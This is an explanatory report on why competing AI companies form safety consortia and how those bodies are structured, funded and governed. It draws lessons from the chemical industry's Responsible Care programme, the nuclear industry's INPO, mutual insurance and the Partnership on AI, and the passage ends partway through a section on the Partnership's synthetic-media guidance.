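# Industry consortia for AI safety: why competing companies form them and how they are structured

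## What an industry consortium is and how one is put together

An industry consortium is a standing body through which several companies, often competitors, fund and govern shared work. Computer companies have used consortia for decades, for instance to write the standards behind the World Wide Web or to certify Wi-Fi equipment. Since 2016, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have set up several to work on safety (preventing harm from AI systems, whether by accident or misuse) and security (protecting those systems, and other software, from attack). They include the Partnership on AI (2016), the Frontier Model Forum (2023), the Coalition for Secure AI (2024) and the Open Secure AI Alliance (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Companies join for reasons that range from sharing costs to influencing rules they expect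 to have to follow.

An industry consortium has money, people to do the work and a way of making decisions, and it binds only those who sign its membership contract. These features identify a consortium more reliably than its name does. Updegrove (2007), a lawyer who had helped form more than 50 consortia, reports in *Legal Considerations* that there is no agreed vocabulary for them, so "forum", "alliance" and "special interest group" can all mean the same kind of body. A one-off joint pledge, like the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, has signatories but no budget, and each company carries out its promises alone. A regulator, unlike a consortium, has legal power over companies that never agreed to its rules.

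The line between a consortium and a lobbying group is blurrier, because one organisation can do both technical work and lobbying, as US tax law allows many consortia to do. The sensible test is which of the two takes up most of its effort. Formal standards organisations differ from consortia mainly in procedure. They are accredited by an outside body, which in the United States is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and they have to give the affected interests a hearing. Consortia choose their own procedures, so they can move faster, according to Mondaq's *Standard Setting and Consortium Structures*, but they often hear from fewer interests, and some companies join in the hope of getting a proprietary element into the final standard.

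### Three legal homes

Founders who want their own organization usually incorporate a non-profit company. The company can sign contracts, hire staff, own copyrights and open a bank account, and it shields members from liability for one another's acts. Updegrove warns that without a company, the law may treat the group as a partnership and hold every member liable for what one of them did in the group's name.

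US founders then choose a tax category. A charity, or 501(c)(3) after the section of the tax code, can offer donors a tax deduction, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) allows it only limited lobbying. A trade association, or 501(c)(6), serves the common business interest of its members. The IRS lets it lobby on matters relevant to its purpose, as long as it works to improve conditions across a line of business rather than serving individual members. According to Updegrove, the vast majority of tax-exempt technology consortia are trade associations.

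Incorporation is quick, but the tax ruling takes months. In early 2026 the IRS was deciding 80% of applications within 210 days on the form that trade associations use, and within 191 days on the full charity form. A consortium can operate while it waits if it takes care to roughly break even. Updegrove (2006), in the companion guide *Business Considerations*, estimated that most consortia cost less than $500,000 a year to run and that one with its own staff needed at least $250,000. The board controls the consortium, and the bylaws determine which members are entitled to sit on it.

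A faster route is to become a hosted project, a consortium that runs inside an existing foundation and uses its legal, financial and administrative services. The Linux Foundation, a US non-profit best known for supporting the Linux operating system, hosts more than 100 such foundations. Dolan (2023), a senior vice-president there, promised in *Why host your Foundation at The Linux Foundation?* to set up a new foundation within a week. This was a sales pitch, so a week is probably the best case. Setting up costs nothing if the founders accept open licences, open governance and neutral ownership of the project's name and web domains. The Linux Foundation keeps 9% of the first million dollars a project raises and 6% of anything above that.

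Rivals may care more about having a neutral owner than about the low price. According to Dolan, companies generally do not trust one another to hold a community's shared assets. In exchange, the founders give up some control, since the host holds the money and has a say over the charter. Updegrove also heard complaints about hosts that charged a lot for poor service, especially where hosting was a sideline.

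OASIS Open is a standards consortium that hosts the Coalition for Secure AI. Its *Open Project Rules* (2022) allow a single sponsor to start a project if the sponsor's dues reach a set minimum and it names at least one technical contributor. Several sponsors can also pool their dues to reach the minimum.

A government agency can also convene the group. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency, invited companies into an AI consortium through a notice in the Federal Register (2023) and reworked it in May 2026. Applicants send a letter of interest describing their technical capabilities, and NIST takes complete letters on a first come, first served basis. It promised to begin its first review of applicants within 60 days of the 2026 notice. Each organisation signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint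 research with a federal laboratory, which must name every individual who takes part. Members do not have to set up the consortium themselves, but they do not own it. NIST (2026) told existing members that they need not reapply but must sign an amendment accepting its changes, whereas in a stand-alone body the board would have voted on them.

### From the charter to the exit

Founders begin with a charter, whose most important clause defines the consortium's scope. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2024) covers threats such as model theft and poisoned training data, but not misinformation, bias, hateful content or the generation of malware. These exclusions are hard to reverse because OASIS Open's rules let a project's board clarify or narrow its scope but never widen it.

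The founders next decide how to admit members. Updegrove advises them to accept every applicant that meets published criteria, since outsiders are slow to adopt standards that a closed group controls. He makes an exception for founders who already hold most of the market and can count on adoption anyway. Some bodies admit members by invitation only.

Members then choose a tier, a class of membership with its own fee and rights. Updegrove likens the pricing to an airline's: founders divide up the consortium's benefits and sell different bundles to different classes of member. Control over strategy ranks highest, followed by influence over technical work, early access, and basic information. A company that wants no influence has little reason to pay, because it can free ride on the published results that others fund.

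In 2006 Updegrove thought $25,000 to $50,000 was typical for the top tier of an important consortium. Prices in AI are now much higher. The Agentic AI Foundation is a Linux Foundation project for the open-source software and protocols used by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. It charges companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation $350,000 a year for Platinum membership, $200,000 for Gold, and $5,000 to $75,000 for Silver, depending on headcount. A Platinum member has a guaranteed board seat, while Gold members can nominate candidates for a shared one. Approved universities, non-profits and government bodies join free but have no vote. The foundation caps Platinum at eight members, who together pay $2.8 million a year at list price. All eight places are taken, so a newcomer cannot now buy a guaranteed board seat.

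Each sponsor of an OASIS Open project can appoint one voting member to the project's board, regardless of how much it pays. The price list in *Join an Open Project* sets the fee at $1,300 to $31,500 for an ordinary sponsor and $70,000 for a Premier sponsor. A company with nine employees can have the same vote as Google for $2,600. The Premier fee also buys publicity and the right to direct up to $20,000 of the dues to a service of the sponsor's choice, if the board agrees.

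The governing board consists of the members' representatives and decides budget, scope and admission. Most consortia separate it, to varying degrees, from a technical steering committee, which directs the work. At OASIS Open, the board creates the committee and decides how to choose its members, and the committee sends one voting expert to the board. The board may consult the committee about a release or a specification but may not delegate the approval. When the Coalition for Secure AI formed its committee in October 2024, OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024) announced that the committee would oversee releases. Under OASIS Open's general rules, the sponsors' board still gives final approval.

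Working groups draft the documents. Anyone may contribute to an OASIS Open project without paying, after signing an agreement that licenses the contribution to everybody. An outsider who pays nothing can therefore write a good part of a document, but the board decides whether it becomes official.

That licence is one piece of the intellectual-property policy, which is often the slowest part to negotiate. Updegrove observes that large companies rarely join before they have seen the final text, because they fear having to license a patent by accident or discovering that another member has slipped its own patent into the shared standard. He traces these fears to 1996, when Dell settled a case with the US Federal Trade Commission by giving up royalties on patents it had failed to disclose to a standards body. Open licences remove much of the problem. CoSAI releases its documents and code under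 standard licences that let anyone reuse them, and its charter excludes a member's internal work from the project unless the member chooses to contribute it.

Confidentiality rules depend on what members plan to share. OASIS Open requires projects to hold their technical discussions on public, archived channels and to publish a note of every meeting's outcomes. This works well for writing a guidance document, but not for talking about a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Companies that want to exchange that kind of information need closed meetings and non-disclosure agreements. Whatever the subject, competitors also need an antitrust policy, overseen by a lawyer, to keep safety discussions from turning to prices or output.

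A member can easily leave a consortium, but under OASIS Open's *OASIS Membership Agreement*, for example, it forfeits the dues it has paid and must still pay any it owes.

### A Linux Foundation charter in detail

The Confidential Computing Consortium promotes hardware and software that protect data while a computer is processing it. It is a security body, not an AI body specifically, but its full contract is public in the Linux Foundation's *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*. The agreement includes the consortium's charter, which dates from August 2019, with amendments up to May 2025.

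| | Premier | General | Associate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Any company | Any company | Approved non-profits, open-source projects, government bodies |
| Annual fee | $60,000 | $5,000 to $30,000, by headcount | $0 |
| Governing board | One seat each | One elected seat per ten members, at least one and at most four | No seat |
| Technical advisory council | One vote each | May observe | May observe |
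| Outreach committee | One vote each | Non-voting representative | No seat |

Every member must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which costs a company with 5,000 or more employees at least another $20,000 a year. A Premier seat therefore costs a large company at least $80,000 a year. New companies with fewer than 100 employees can have their first twelve months in the consortium free.

Suppose ten Premier and forty General members join, and each General member has about a thousand employees and so pays $20,000. The Premier members contribute $600,000 and the General members $800,000. The Linux Foundation keeps $114,000 of the total. The ten Premier members have ten votes on the board and the forty General members have four, so the General members supply 57% of the money but have 29% of the votes.

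The board can make decisions at a meeting only if at least half of its voting representatives attend, which is seven of the fourteen. Ordinary business needs a simple majority of those present, so four votes could pass the budget if only seven attended. An electronic ballot needs a majority of all the representatives, which is eight. Amending the charter takes two-thirds of the entire board, or ten votes, and the Linux Foundation's approval. The Premier members could therefore amend the charter without any votes from the General members' representatives, if they all agreed and the Linux Foundation approved.

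OASIS Open sets a stricter test, a "special majority", for some decisions, such as approving a specification. Its *Special Majority* defines this for technical committees as two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against. Under this rule, four opponents on a board of fourteen could block a proposal that the other ten supported.

A Premier member of the Confidential Computing Consortium votes on the budget, the officers, the policies and any programme for certifying products. It votes twice on whether to adopt a new technical project, once on the board and once on the technical council, because both must approve. A university with a free Associate membership has no vote on any of this, but it can attend general meetings, observe the technical council and call itself a member. Its engineers can also write code, since the Linux Foundation requires its projects to let anyone take part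 in technical work without paying. Dolan describes that rule as "explicitly not pay-to-play". This description fits the individual software projects, each of which has its own technical charter, but it fits the technical council poorly because only Premier members can appoint its voting members.

Under the admission clause, the board may not reject a company for competing with a member, and any criteria it sets must be reasonable and apply to everyone equally. A Premier member initially commits for two years, and after that it must give notice by December 1 to avoid paying for the next year.

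The charter contains little about expulsion. It refers to the Linux Foundation's policy on members in good standing, which the agreement mentions in connection with unpaid fees. No clause in the charter requires members to use what the consortium produces or lets the board remove a member over the safety of that member's products. A consortium that wanted such powers would have to write them into its charter, and its founders would have to accept that they might one day be subject to them.

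### The companies and their ties

CoSAI's founding sponsors include most of the kinds of company that matter here. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Google is also a cloud provider, renting out computing power as Amazon and Microsoft do. NVIDIA and Intel make chips, and Wiz and Chainguard sell security products. PayPal, another founding sponsor, is better described as a user of AI than as a supplier.

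These companies depend on one another for business. Chip makers sell to cloud providers, which rent computers to developers and resell the developers' models to business customers. Security firms protect all of them and build products on the same models. Some of the companies also invest in others. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's.

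Voting rules take little account of minority investments between members. The Confidential Computing Consortium treats a company and its subsidiaries as a single member, but it defines a subsidiary as a firm more than half owned by its parent, so a minority investor and the company it has funded each keep a vote. The eight Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation that the Linux Foundation (2025) announced include Anthropic and its investors Google and Amazon (through its cloud business), as well as OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which had grown to 146 members, then appointed a director from Amazon's cloud business to chair its board. Separate votes are defensible because investors and developers often want different things, but the eight seats may represent fewer than eight independent interests.

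## Why competitors join, and what chemical and nuclear firms achieved

Companies that join a safety consortium pay fees, lend it staff and risk telling their rivals too much. Scholars of industry associations have proposed several reasons why companies join anyway, and each implies something different about who will join and how members will behave.

### What members expect to gain

The public tends to judge a dangerous industry as a whole. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one chemical company also hurt the share prices of others. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox had compared this shared reputation to a fishing ground, which a few boats can spoil for everyone.

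If reputation is the motive, large companies with well-known names and little business outside the industry should be the keenest members. General Electric made a lot of chemicals, but few people thought of it as a chemical company, so it had less to lose. Codes of conduct should also be rare in industries that people trust. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and found such codes only in industries that citizens and officials saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. But a company with this motive can protect its reputation with publicity instead of safety work.

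Members may also hope to prevent a law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in 2000. Citizens have to spend time and money to organise and lobby for regulation, so an industry can deter them by cleaning up just enough that campaigning no longer seems worthwhile. The model predicts that companies will do more when the threat of a law grows. The economists found that toxic releases fell faster in US states where more people belonged to conservation groups. Both sides can benefit, since citizens get cleaner air without a campaign and companies avoid a law, but companies have little reason to continue once the threat fades.

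Saving money is a simpler motive. A safety technique can cost a lot to discover but little to copy, so a company that funds the research alone bears the full cost while its rivals get much of the benefit. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects AI companies to do too little exploratory safety research for this reason. Companies that pool money for this research should concentrate on work that every member can use and none hopes to sell.

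Members can also learn from their rivals. Companies with the weakest safety practices have the most to learn, so they are probably the most eager to join. The leaders probably won't share what they know unless they value a better reputation for the whole industry more than keeping that knowledge to themselves. In practice, the weakest companies may not learn much. King and Lenox cite a study of 16 chemical plants in which information flowed more easily among companies that were already fairly advanced.

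Other companies want a standard that their products already meet. One would expect them to join early and pay for control over the text. The high prices of top-tier memberships fit this prediction, although a company that cared only about safety might also want a vote.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), added that a company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. For example, a safety test that costs every developer $10 million would take 10% of a year's revenue at a company with annual revenue of $100 million, but 0.1% at one with $10 billion. Large members with this motive would be likely to favour requirements with high fixed costs, and smaller companies would be likely to object. But an expensive test may still be necessary for safety.

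The least flattering reason to join is to hide poor safety performance or deflect blame for it. King and Lenox point out that a common code makes good and bad companies look alike to outsiders. After an accident, a careless member can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. If this is why companies join, the industry's worst performers should sign up in large numbers and then put less effort into safety.

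Most companies probably have several of these motives at once. They will mention only the respectable ones in their press releases, so their behaviour after joining is better evidence of why they joined.

### Why a common interest is not enough

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that groups with a common interest often fail to act on it, and that large groups fail more often than small ones.

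Suppose six firms each have a 5% chance per year of an accident that costs every firm 10, whoever caused it. For 0.5 a year, a firm can do safety work that cuts its own chance to 2%. This saves the firm an expected 0.3 a year (3% of 10), which is less than the work costs. But it also saves each of the other five firms 0.3, so the industry saves 1.8 for 0.5. If all six did the work, each would spend 0.5 and save 1.8, for a net gain of 1.3. But a firm that left the work to the other five would save 1.5 and spend nothing. Each firm therefore prefers to free ride, so none of them does the work.

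Now suppose one firm is so large that it bears half of the industry's loss. An accident that costs the industry 60 costs this firm 30, so the safety work saves it 0.9. It will pay the 0.5 even if nobody else does. It would also gain by paying for a rival's safety work, since an accident at the rival would hurt it just as much. King and Lenox make a similar argument about DuPont, which had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it might have given its technology to poor performers.

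The size of the group matters for the same reason. If three equal firms share the loss of 60, each saves 0.6 by doing the work, which is enough for it to act on its own, but if four share it, each saves 0.45, which is not enough. With 180 firms, roughly the membership of the US chemical industry's trade association in the late 1990s, each saves 0.01.

A penalty of just over 0.2 would persuade the original six firms to do the work, as long as somebody could check who had done it. Research may not need a penalty. If one firm spent 0.5 on a technique that cut every firm's chance of an accident to 2% and cost nothing to adopt, it would save 1.8 and have good reason to give the technique away. A consortium should therefore find it much easier to share knowledge than to get its members to act on it, because acting on it usually costs something.

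According to King and Lenox, researchers who tested Olson's theory on companies' political activity got conflicting results, perhaps because the studies covered such different settings.

### When AI developers would cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They describe a race in which the first company to develop a system earns the most. If one company skimps on safety to go faster, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to skimp too. The companies may end up in the same order as before, but with more dangerous products.

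Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they do not usually race in this way. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, self-regulation, lawsuits and customers have made it expensive to sell an unsafe drug. They think these pressures are weaker in AI because neither buyers nor regulators can easily judge how safe a system is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

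In their model each of two companies either cooperates, which means maintaining an acceptable level of safety work, or defects. Let *a* be a company's payoff if both cooperate, *b* its payoff if it cooperates alone, *c* its payoff if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* its payoff if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

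With the invented values *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, the company should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If *b*, the value of cooperating alone, rose to 0.5, a probability above one-third would be enough. But if *c*, the value of defecting against a cooperative rival, rose to 4, the company would do better to defect in a single round, however much it trusted the other. The companies would then need to meet repeatedly, so that one that defected could expect retaliation.

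Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that favour cooperation: high trust, a large gain from cooperating together, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from cheating, and a large loss if everybody cheats. A consortium can improve several of these conditions. For example, members can build trust by disclosing what they are doing, and joint research increases the gain from cooperation. The researchers recommend both, along with correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. These measures don't require companies to stop competing on their products.

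The model is simplified. It treats safety as all or nothing and assumes that each company can tell what the other is doing. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that being first may matter less than they assume, which would weaken the race. They cite the chemical and nuclear industries as examples where companies tried to solve a similar problem themselves, with quite different results.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

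In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The company later had another leak at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 40% to 58%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

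The industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989 and which became a condition of membership. The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted a version.

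The codes listed what companies had to organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. The association could in principle expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on one another.

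King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a US government database in which factories report their emissions, to follow 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The number of companies in Responsible Care rose from 130 to 160 between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

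The companies that had joined by 1990 were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than the rest, as the reputation motive predicts. They were also dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business, so they may have joined for cover, but they could equally have wanted to learn. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 non-members began improving faster while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that stayed out.

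It is less certain that members improved more slowly than that they failed to improve faster. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left in those years. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accounted for the fact that companies choose whether to join. A company might join because it already plans to clean up, or because it is struggling to, and either would distort a simple comparison of members and non-members. They looked for factors that influenced a company's decision to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey,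 joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to become a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. The method works only if cleaner technology does not spread from one plant to the other, an assumption they checked with statistical tests.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out roughly four years of that decline. In an earlier draft with a smaller sample, they found no average effect on pollution per employee in most tests and an increase of 7% to 9% in a few. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version showed that the programme made the average member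 cleaner.

The industry disputed that the early research described its current programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association's Terry Yosie replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. He also noted that the World Summit on Sustainable Development had recognised Responsible Care. None of these points addressed whether members had cut their emissions faster than other companies.

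From 2005, however, the association required every member to hire an accredited outside auditor and complete its first audit by the end of 2007. The auditors visited headquarters and plants to check that each company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but they did not hold it to a particular level of emissions. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) adds that laws and regulations already covered 75% of Responsible Care's provisions by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

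Two studies have tested the audits by comparing members with non-members before and after 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), published under the same title as the 2013 draft, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. These results do not rule out a small benefit, which would still matter in an industry where accidents cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. But they make it hard to argue that weak checking was the programme's only fault. Auditors who check paperwork can confirm that a company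 has a plan without learning whether the plan is any good.

Andrew King was more hopeful. He wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The reforms followed the criticism, but the later studies found no improvement in emissions or accidents.

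Barnett and King found that after Responsible Care began, an accident at one company did less damage to the share prices of the others. That may have been what the members wanted, but it did nothing for people who lived near the plants.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because operators had realised that one company's accident could close down the business of all the others.

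The institute sends teams to inspect each plant, and these include experienced staff from other operators who can recognize a badly run control room. The teams report their findings to the plant's management and recommend changes, and the institute grades the plant. According to Rees, the institute's president showed each company's grades to the operators' chief executives at a private annual meeting, where an executive whose plant had done badly had to face others whose businesses depended on that plant.

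The institute has no legal power to punish anyone, unlike FINRA, the private body that disciplines US brokers. But it can pass information about operators to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. King and Lenox report that the institute had twice given the NRC its private assessment of an operator. The NRC then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Trout, drawing on Rees, describes how the institute got one operator's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by passing damaging information to the NRC.

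Trout regards the result as an unusually effective case of self-regulation, and Askell and colleagues report that researchers generally rate the institute above Responsible Care. But the evidence is weaker than for chemicals because nobody can compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries, almost all companies tend to join a programme at the same time. The United States has not had another Three Mile Island, but serious reactor accidents are so rare that a few decades without one is weak evidence of the institute's effect. The commission also tightened its own rules after 1979, so some of the improvement would probably have come without the institute.

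Still, the commission was already regulating reactors before Three Mile Island, and it did not prevent the accident. The institute added frequent inspections by people who ran similar plants. They could make a lagging chief executive uncomfortable, and the commission's power gave that executive a reason to listen. The institute deserves credit for finding problems and spreading good practice, but because it had a regulator to turn to, its record is little evidence of what it could have achieved without one.

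Several other conditions also differed between the two industries.

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 180 in the association, and many more outside it | A few dozen operators, all members |
| Competition | Strong | Limited by government regulation |
| Who checked | Each company checked itself, with optional peer review from 1996; outside auditors from 2005 | The institute's teams, including staff from other operators |
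| What they checked | Management practices | How the plant was run |
| What a laggard faced | Gentle pressure and offers of help | A poor grade in front of its peers, a higher insurance premium, or referral to the regulator |
| Regulator's role | Enforced the law separately | Had an agreement with the institute and could act on its findings |

Nobody can say which condition mattered most, because there are only two industries and they differ in so many ways. King and Lenox think a programme may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge a company. Outsiders took part in Responsible Care's audits but did not judge plants by their emissions. Weak competition probably also helped nuclear operators, because a company loses little by telling its rivals how to run a plant better if they cannot take its customers.

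Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few. But they compete far more directly, and in the United States they do not need an operating licence that a regulator could revoke.

A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that built the reactor, and embarrassing details about both companies began to come out in court. Trout reports that other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did.

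### Insurance as an enforcer

Nuclear operators also have a financial reason to take the institute seriously. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) insures only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections when it sets premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more every year, even without an accident. NEIL is a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, who share the losses and so have a direct interest in one another's safety. In the example of the six firms, the insurer would need to offer a discount of just over 0.2 to make the safety work worthwhile.

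Before the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators bought liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a group of ordinary commercial insurers. A 1975 change to US law also required them to contribute to one another's losses after a major accident. This gave them a shared financial stake, yet they did not set up an effective self-regulatory body until after Three Mile Island. Trout concludes that mutual insurers are better than ordinary ones at solving this kind of problem, and that it helps if members pay in advance. But the accident had just given operators a strong reason to cooperate, so the form of the insurance may have mattered less than its timing suggests.

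Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Governments would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual that the developers owned together. The mutual could inspect its members, charge the riskier ones more and pay for safety research. It would keep much of the benefit because it covered every frontier developer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research behind the proposal.

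Insurers do not always make their customers safer. Trout cites research showing that cyber insurers hire lawyers who bury damaging information, which protects the policyholder from lawsuits but leaves others at greater risk. AI has not yet caused the kind of catastrophe the policies would cover, so insurers would have little data for setting prices. Trout also estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion, far less than the worst accidents might cost. If insurance were voluntary, overconfident founders would tend to buy too little, and their companies are the ones that most need oversight.

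## The Partnership on AI and the US government's AI safety consortium, two bodies with broad membership

The technology companies that founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 promised to share its board equally with outsiders, whereas chemical companies ran Responsible Care themselves and nuclear operators ran the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In 2024 the US government recruited more than 200 organisations into an AI safety consortium, including universities, hospitals and state agencies as well as AI companies.

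### How the Partnership on AI began

The Partnership on AI grew out of conversations among research scientists at Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*, they had been talking for about a year when the companies announced the Partnership in New York in September 2016. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google owned, was also a founder. Google DeepMind (2016) described the aims as improving public understanding of AI and agreeing on best practices for the field's hardest ethical questions. Fortune (2016) reported that the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments.

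Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who co-chaired the Partnership, wanted it to be "fiercely independent". He told Xconomy, in *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, that people from policy, law, science and society would balance the companies on the board. The founders probably also expected outside members to make the Partnership's work more credible. People will suspect a company of going easy on itself when it writes the rules for its own products, and they have less reason to if the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had a say.

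Apple soon took a sixth company seat, and the Partnership recruited six directors from non-profit organisations to match. The bylaws still require equal numbers from each side, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, so the companies cannot outvote the others. Google and DeepMind take turns filling a shared seat. The directors approve the research strategy and every new partner, but they may not decide what an individual project concludes. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) reports that in 2024 the directors each worked an average of one hour a week, unpaid, and 28 employees carried out the Partnership's work.

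The Partnership is a charity rather than a trade association. Each member company makes an annual charitable contribution, and the main corporate funding goes to general running costs instead of projects the donors choose, which stops a company from paying for a study that suits its interests. A company can still withdraw its funding by leaving. In 2025, companies supplied 53% of the Partnership's income and philanthropic funders supplied the other 47%, so it could survive the loss of any one company but would struggle if they all left.

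### Two departures in 2020

Access Now, an international digital-rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" there. Access Now had joined hoping to influence companies, but did not find that the Partnership had changed their attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other mass-surveillance technology, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support one because its members disagreed so deeply.

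VentureBeat pointed out that the Partnership's members included Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, and the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported campaigns to ban it. The Partnership published an educational guide to the technology and took no position on whether anyone should use it. It had earlier opposed the use of algorithms to decide which defendants to hold before trial, but that position probably did not threaten any important product of its founders.

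Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that its programmes had been running for only two years. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect. She saw early signs of progress, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Entering a contest is a small change in a company's conduct, however. She also credited the Partnership with influencing how some companies handled fairness, but she declined to name them, so outsiders could not check the claim.

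Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to police during the mass protests of June 2020, four months before Access Now resigned. The Partnership had not asked them to stop, and public anger seems to have persuaded them within weeks.

The other departure was Baidu, the Chinese search company, which had joined in October 2018 as the only Chinese member. Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) quotes a Wired report in which Lyons attributed the decision to Baidu's weaker finances. Baidu said that it shared the Partnership's vision and was discussing renewal. Neither Lyons nor Baidu blamed politics, although the headline suggested a connection. According to Lyons, Baidu hoped to rejoin in 2021, but Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists neither Baidu nor any other Chinese AI developer as a partner.

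### The guidance and whether companies followed it

Access Now's main criticism was that membership did not change companies. The Partnership's later work gives some evidence on this, because its staff have tried to find out what companies did with its two best-known sets of guidance.

In February 2023, the Partnership on AI published *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a voluntary framework for images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. It covers the companies that build the tools, the people who create content with them, and the platforms and publishers that distribute the content. The Partnership asked organisations that supported the framework to describe how they had applied it, and *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) analyses the first 11 cases.

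Some of these describe actual decisions. The BBC replaced the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous to protect their identities, and told viewers so in the narration and captions. CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, considered a similar technique for a confidential source but decided against it, partly because its audience did not yet know enough about synthetic media. TikTok gave users a switch for labelling what they had made with AI. Other organisations only acknowledged in general terms that creative freedom and safety can conflict.

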